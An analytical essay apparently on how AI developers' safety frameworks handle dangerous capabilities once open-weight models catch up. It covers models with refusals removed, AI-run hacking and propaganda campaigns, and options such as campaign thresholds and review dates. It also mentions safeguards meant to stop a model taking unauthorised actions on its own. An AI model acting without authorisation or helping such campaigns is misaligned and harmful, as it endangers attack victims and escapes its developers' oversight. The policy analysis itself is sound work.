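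All these tests used models with their refusals intact, except for two altered models in the terrorism benchmark. Those two helped with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Such models are easy to find, and WYSU reports that the number of models on Hugging Face altered by one popular method has grown about tenfold since 2024. An attacker who downloads one may give up some quality, as CopyCop apparently did, but no longer has to word requests to avoid refusals.

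## What displacement implies for framework thresholds

An attacker who can download a capable model with its refusals already removed has less need to get past the safeguards on a closed one. Developers of closed models therefore have to decide whether a dangerous ability should still trigger safeguards once people can get the same ability elsewhere. The answer depends partly on how they define the threshold.

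An absolute threshold depends only on what the model can do. If a developer decides that any model able to break into a well-defended network by itself needs strong safeguards, a new model with that ability needs them even if ten others already have it. A marginal threshold depends on what the model adds to the tools people already have. Let C be a new model's ability at some harmful task, and B(t) the ability of the best alternative at time t. The two kinds of threshold apply when

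absolute: C ≥ T

marginal: C − B(t) ≥ M.

T changes only when the developer changes it, but B(t) rises whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model. Under a marginal threshold, a closed model that needed safeguards in spring may no longer need them in autumn, even though the model hasn't changed.

Some thresholds are worded as marginal but work like absolute ones because their baseline is fixed. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons uses a baseline in which people have access only to the best models of 2023. None of these baselines changed when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Developers mostly take other companies' models into account later, when they decide which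 safeguards are sufficient.

### What developers may do when other models are less protected

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule. The company may lower its safeguards for a type of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are. Fortune reported that the rule drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

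The requirement to stay more protective is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It could work between closed services, because if two companies both followed it, neither could drop below the other. It does much less when the other model is open-weight, because users can strip out that model's safeguards, so almost any monitoring would be more protective. OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk then becomes the main limit on how far it can lower its safeguards.

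GLM-5.3 may already be the kind of model the rule describes. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold for hacking by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. GLM-5.3 found thousands of flaws by Z.ai's count and built working attacks on Firefox. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which requires success against many well-protected systems, and GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome. On this evidence, OpenAI might have grounds to review the safeguards on a model rated High, but not on Astra.

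Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may become less safe.

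Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to it, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the report. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

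Anthropic has also promised to delay its models in some circumstances. For instance, if its competitors all have strong precautions, it will delay until its own match theirs. But this promise covers only models that can automate AI research, so it wouldn't apply to a model whose main danger was hacking.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it prefers honesty about the constraints to promises a company wouldn't keep.

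Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company considers what other public models can do when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold. It also considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have misused similar ones. The company reasons that if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also protect the model's weights less strictly if comparable models have weaker security.

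Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't make this comparison conditional on a public announcement or on staying more protective than the other developer. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Meta compares each new frontier model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies'. According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it uses the comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests and safeguards, and it publishes the reference models' results next to its own. The framework's governance chapter doesn't provide for Meta to weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weak. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, a model reaches the "high risk" threshold when its abilities could contribute substantially to one of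 the scenarios leading to a catastrophe.

The European Union's Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must normally have independent evaluators test their models. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid this by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The two models must have similar benchmark scores and be alike in other ways, such as their architecture. A developer can't use a rival's poorly protected model as the comparison.

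It isn't clear whether any developer has used weak safeguards elsewhere to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, and its decision on Astra, days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, went in the opposite direction. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it was preparing for had "not yet arisen". Google DeepMind could consider other models in a release decision without outsiders noticing. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's 2025 comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but that informed a decision to publish a model, not to reduce the safeguards on one.

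### Campaigns too small for a safety framework

Most automated campaigns cause far less harm than these frameworks address. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GTG-1002 broke into a handful of organisations, and Anthropic reported no damage near that scale.

OpenAI's High threshold for hacking can still affect smaller campaigns, because it depends on the model's ability rather than the size of any one attack. A model can reach it, for example, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The resulting safeguards may stop thieves as well as hostile states. But a model that can only automate attacks on poorly defended targets could stay below the threshold, and many of ARTEX's victims may have been poorly defended.

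OpenAI doesn't track propaganda under its framework because it concluded that persuasion didn't meet all five criteria for tracking a risk. The criteria include that the harm was impossible with the tools of 2021 and that it is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a much lower bar and was written to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It sorts hacking ability into three tiers, and all three include campaigns as examples, from coordinated campaigns against several organisations in the lowest tier to campaigns that the model directs itself in the highest.

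A threshold limited to a "single incident" could leave out a large fraud operation. Ten thousand thefts of $100,000 each would cost $1 billion, but they might count as ten thousand incidents. AI agents make this kind of crime easier because they let one operator run many small frauds at once.

The same document lists influence operations as a risk, but OpenAI thinks monitoring after release is a better defence than testing the model beforehand. So in practice, the teams that enforce usage policies still deal with propaganda.

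None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic still puts its strictest automatic blocks for hacking on its most capable models, so a developer can have strong safeguards against a kind of misuse without a threshold for it. But without a threshold, customers and governments don't know in advance what would make Anthropic add or remove those blocks.

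Google DeepMind has thresholds for hacking and, more tentatively, for harmful manipulation, but both require harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons of mass destruction and the risk that a model undermines human control. The company has no tracked level for hacking yet, but says it may add more levels.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a provision that suits automated campaigns well. Under it, developers should consider the software into which people may foreseeably integrate a model, and the computing power available when the model runs. GTG-1002 depended on such software to turn Claude's separate jobs into an attack. Testing a model without such software could miss much of what the model can do in a campaign.

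| Framework | If other developers' models are less protected | Campaigns short of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | May lower safeguards under strict conditions, with a public announcement | Partly covered for hacking; propaganda left to usage rules and investigations |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Has no comparable rule in its provisions on accepting risk | Hacking tiers mention campaigns; propaganda left mainly to monitoring |
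| Anthropic | May argue that its own models add little risk, sometimes with board and trust approval | Left to the usage policy |
| Google DeepMind | Counts other models' abilities and safeguards when deciding on a release | No lower level for hacking yet |
| Meta | Uses other models to anticipate risks and choose tests | Left to Meta's wider AI governance |
| EU Code of Practice | No exemption from outside testing on the basis of an unsafe model | Applies to systemic risks |

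### Whether other developers' models should count

The practical argument for marginal thresholds is that safeguards inconvenience people even when they stop no attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse and could slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex might have to review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API would stop.

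Displacement increases the number of legitimate tasks a filter interrupts for each campaign it prevents. Suppose a filter interrupts 1,000 legitimate tasks for each campaign it blocks. If every blocked attacker gives up, it interrupts 1,000 for each campaign it prevents. If nine in ten carry on elsewhere and do as much damage, that number rises to 10,000. Some of the interrupted work is defensive, as when closed models refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs. The security specialists who opposed the June export ban also made an argument about marginal effect when they said that other models could already do what had alarmed the government about Fable.

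But some of Astra's interruptions occur because OpenAI also designed the safeguards to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. A poorly protected rival is no reason to relax that protection, because it protects customers from the model's own actions rather than protecting the public from customers' misuse.

Vetted access spares some defenders these interruptions, so the argument from burden is strongest for people whom a developer can't easily vet.

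A moving baseline lets small increases in danger add up, for closed models as well as for successive open-weight releases. Suppose a new model needs extra safeguards only if it is more than 5 points more dangerous than the best one already available. If ten developers then release models in turn, each adding 4 points, none of the models needs extra safeguards, but the last is 40 points more dangerous than the one available at the start. A fixed baseline or a limit on the total increase would prevent this.

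One developer's relaxed safeguards can also become part of the baseline for others. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards because of GLM-5.3, Google DeepMind could count OpenAI's model as another capable model with weak protection when it next decided on a release. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the less careful developer's wouldn't bind Google DeepMind.

Even when an open-weight model is equally capable, a closed service without safeguards would spare attackers the cost and trouble of self-hosting and let them run many copies at once. Hosting companies offer similar convenience with open-weight models, so this advantage is smaller than it would be if attackers had to self-host. But a host can close an attacker's account, and relaxing the safeguards on closed models would reduce attackers' need to find a careless host.

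I also have doubts about letting developers judge whether a rival's model is equally dangerous. They have a commercial reason to conclude that it is, because weaker safeguards annoy fewer customers. They can also choose which measure from the tests to rely on. Kimi K3 looked far behind the leading closed models when measured by full control of a program, but much closer when measured by partial credit.

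Displacement weakens the case for some safeguards more than others. OpenAI's framework distinguishes between making a model robust against harmful requests, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted users. A refusal may send an attacker to another model, but monitoring still works on attackers who stay. If an open-weight model becomes as capable, a developer could stop blocking some borderline requests but keep watching for misuse campaigns and closing the accounts behind them. That would help legitimate users while preserving the developer's ability to monitor use and cut off access, which it loses once a model is downloaded.

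### How long a safeguard protects

Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold and goes on sale in month 0. The developer takes two months to deploy safeguards, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in month 6. For four months, from month 2 to month 6, attackers can't get that level of ability without facing either safeguards or a weaker model. If W is the time until the open equivalent appears and s is the time needed to deploy the safeguards, the protection lasts

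W − s months, or zero if s is larger than W.

| Open equivalent appears after | Protection if safeguards take two months | Protection if safeguards are ready at release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 2 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 10 months | 12 months |

Because the two-month delay is fixed, the protection falls by half if open developers catch up in four months instead of six. AISI's range of four to seven months would give two to five months of protection, if future models take as long to catch up as past ones did. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in a little under five months, which would leave less than three months of protection.

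A developer can't do much about how fast its rivals work, but it can prepare its safeguards earlier. Each month sooner that they are in place adds a month of protection. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before it formally decides that the model has done so. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" intended to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level. Both companies also require adequate safeguards before they release a model that has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so in principle their customers should never have such a model without them. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to hold the model back. This keeps it from attackers for the extra two months, but ordinary customers and most defenders have to wait too.

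Safeguards don't become useless on the day an open equivalent appears, because some attackers won't switch. Suppose 60 percent of blocked campaigns move to an open-weight model and do half as much harm there. The safeguards prevent 70 percent of the harm. When an equally good open model arrives, the displaced campaigns do full harm, and the safeguards prevent 40 percent. With the dates in the example, the benefit over the first year is:

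- months 2 to 6: 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 months' worth of harm prevented
- months 6 to 12: 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 months' worth

Nearly half of the benefit comes after the supposed end of the protection. This estimate may be too optimistic, because more attackers would probably switch to a better open model. If 90 percent switched after month 6, the second figure would fall to 0.6. Whether to keep an old safeguard therefore depends on the displaced share, which nobody has measured.

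Each new model also starts a new period of protection. With the example's six-month lag and two-month delay, a developer that releases a more dangerous model every three months would always have at least one model whose safeguards blocked capabilities attackers couldn't get from a downloadable model. If the lag were four months, it would have no such model for one month in every three. The value of safeguards keeps shifting to the newest models, so a developer that treats every model above an old threshold alike will put too much effort into the older ones.

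The length of protection, W, also depends on the task. It is already zero for propaganda but may still be several months or more for attacks on well-defended browsers.

### Three ways to handle automated campaigns

Developers could add a threshold for automated misuse campaigns to their safety frameworks, leave such campaigns to usage policies, or tie safeguards to the measured gap between closed and open-weight models and set a date for reviewing those safeguards.

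#### A campaign threshold

A campaign threshold could be based on a simulated attack. For instance, a model might cross it by taking over a small company's network in three out of ten attempts, without human help. The threshold would fit well among Google DeepMind's tracked levels, which already deal with significant harm short of catastrophe. OpenAI could publish a similar test for the middle hacking tier of its Frontier Governance Framework.

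The benefit is that the developer would have to test for the ability and prepare safeguards before release, when the protection would last longest. This approach makes sense if most blocked attackers give up or do much worse with an open-weight model. It also suits long intrusions better than short tasks, because the open-weight models AISI tested were further behind on long attacks.

However, an absolute campaign threshold would soon stop helping developers identify which models deserve extra attention. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once in ten runs in July 2026, and later models will presumably do better. Within a year or so, nearly every new frontier model, closed or open, might meet the threshold. It would then serve as a permanent minimum standard for closed services, which could still be useful.

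A framework threshold would be a poor tool against propaganda. A threshold low enough to include the model CopyCop probably used would cover almost every chatbot, and a higher one would miss campaigns like CopyCop.

#### Usage policies

Usage policies are suited to dealing with campaigns for which open-weight models have long been good enough, since a capability test can't restore an advantage that closed models have already lost. They are also suited to dealing with attackers who respond to a block by rewording the request or opening a new account. Against those attackers, the developer needs good detection and identity checks more than a new threshold.

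The weakness of usage policies is that they mostly set rules for customers and contain fewer commitments about how the developer will catch people who break them. A company could cut the number of its investigators without breaking any published commitment. It could make a firmer commitment by setting targets for how quickly it detects a campaign and how much damage it will tolerate first. OpenAI's framework already describes monitoring for severe harm in roughly these terms, as catching malicious users before they do damage on an unacceptable scale. Applying the idea to ordinary fraud or hacking would require lower limits and many more investigations.

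#### A review date tied to the gap

With a review date, the developer would still use an absolute threshold to decide which safeguards a new model needs. At release, it would estimate when an open-weight model will match the new model and schedule a review for around then. Reviewers would test the best downloadable model on the same tasks, with its refusals removed and with good attack software. They could then keep the safeguards, relax some of them, or extend them if open developers had made less progress than expected.

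This fits the possibility that attackers will switch only once open-weight models are good enough. It also allows for different lags on different tasks. For example, a developer might stop blocking help with published flaws after six months but keep blocking help with building browser exploits.

Companies would have to time their framework reviews to match developments in the technology. Google DeepMind and Meta promise to review their frameworks at least once a year. If an open equivalent appears after six months, an annual review could come six months late. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, have a more suitable schedule. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also provides a useful starting point because it requires the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. One such condition could be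 an open-weight model reaching a specific test score.

A review date is safer than automatic expiry. In the worked example, the safeguards prevent 5.2 months' worth of harm in the first year, and removing them in month 6 would reduce that by 2.4 months. Keeping them until someone makes a case for removal avoids this loss, but if nobody ever does, legitimate users face pointless interruptions. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting narrow filters lapse unless it renews them and keeping monitoring in place unless it has a strong reason to stop.

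Of the three options, a review date depends most on good measurements. It also brings back the rising-baseline problem, because each new open-weight model would become a reason to relax the safeguards on a closed one. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI could do the comparison, which would reduce the developer's temptation to exaggerate a rival's ability. A fixed minimum of monitoring and account checks would limit how far the developer could weaken its safeguards.

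| If displacement looks like this | The best fit is | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Most blocked attackers give up | A campaign threshold | Safeguards prevent harm even after open models catch up |
| Attackers switch but do much worse on long attacks | A campaign threshold, with reviews | The loss of ability lasts only as long as the gap |
| Attackers switch once an open model is good enough | A review date | The benefit of blocking requests falls as the gap closes |
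| Open models are already good enough, as with propaganda | Usage policies | A capability threshold would come too late |
| Attackers return with new accounts or stolen keys | Usage policies | Detection and identity checks matter more than ability |

A developer could combine usage policies with safeguards that block requests, depending on the type of misuse. For propaganda, usage policies are the sensible choice on present evidence. For hacking, I'd put a review date on the blocking safeguards, because the gap between closed and open-weight models is real but has closed quickly for some tasks. Fraud is harder to place because nobody has measured how much a better model helps a scammer. Until someone does, usage policies are the reasonable default.

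Unlike publishing weights, relaxing a filter on a closed service is reversible. The developer could loosen the filter for a random group of customers, keep monitoring all of them, and compare how much misuse it finds and how much legitimate work it interrupts in each group. If misuse rose sharply in the group with the looser filter, the original filter had been preventing some misuse, and the developer could restore it. The comparison wouldn't show what blocked attackers did on other models, but it would reduce the guesswork about how many of them still wanted to use this one.
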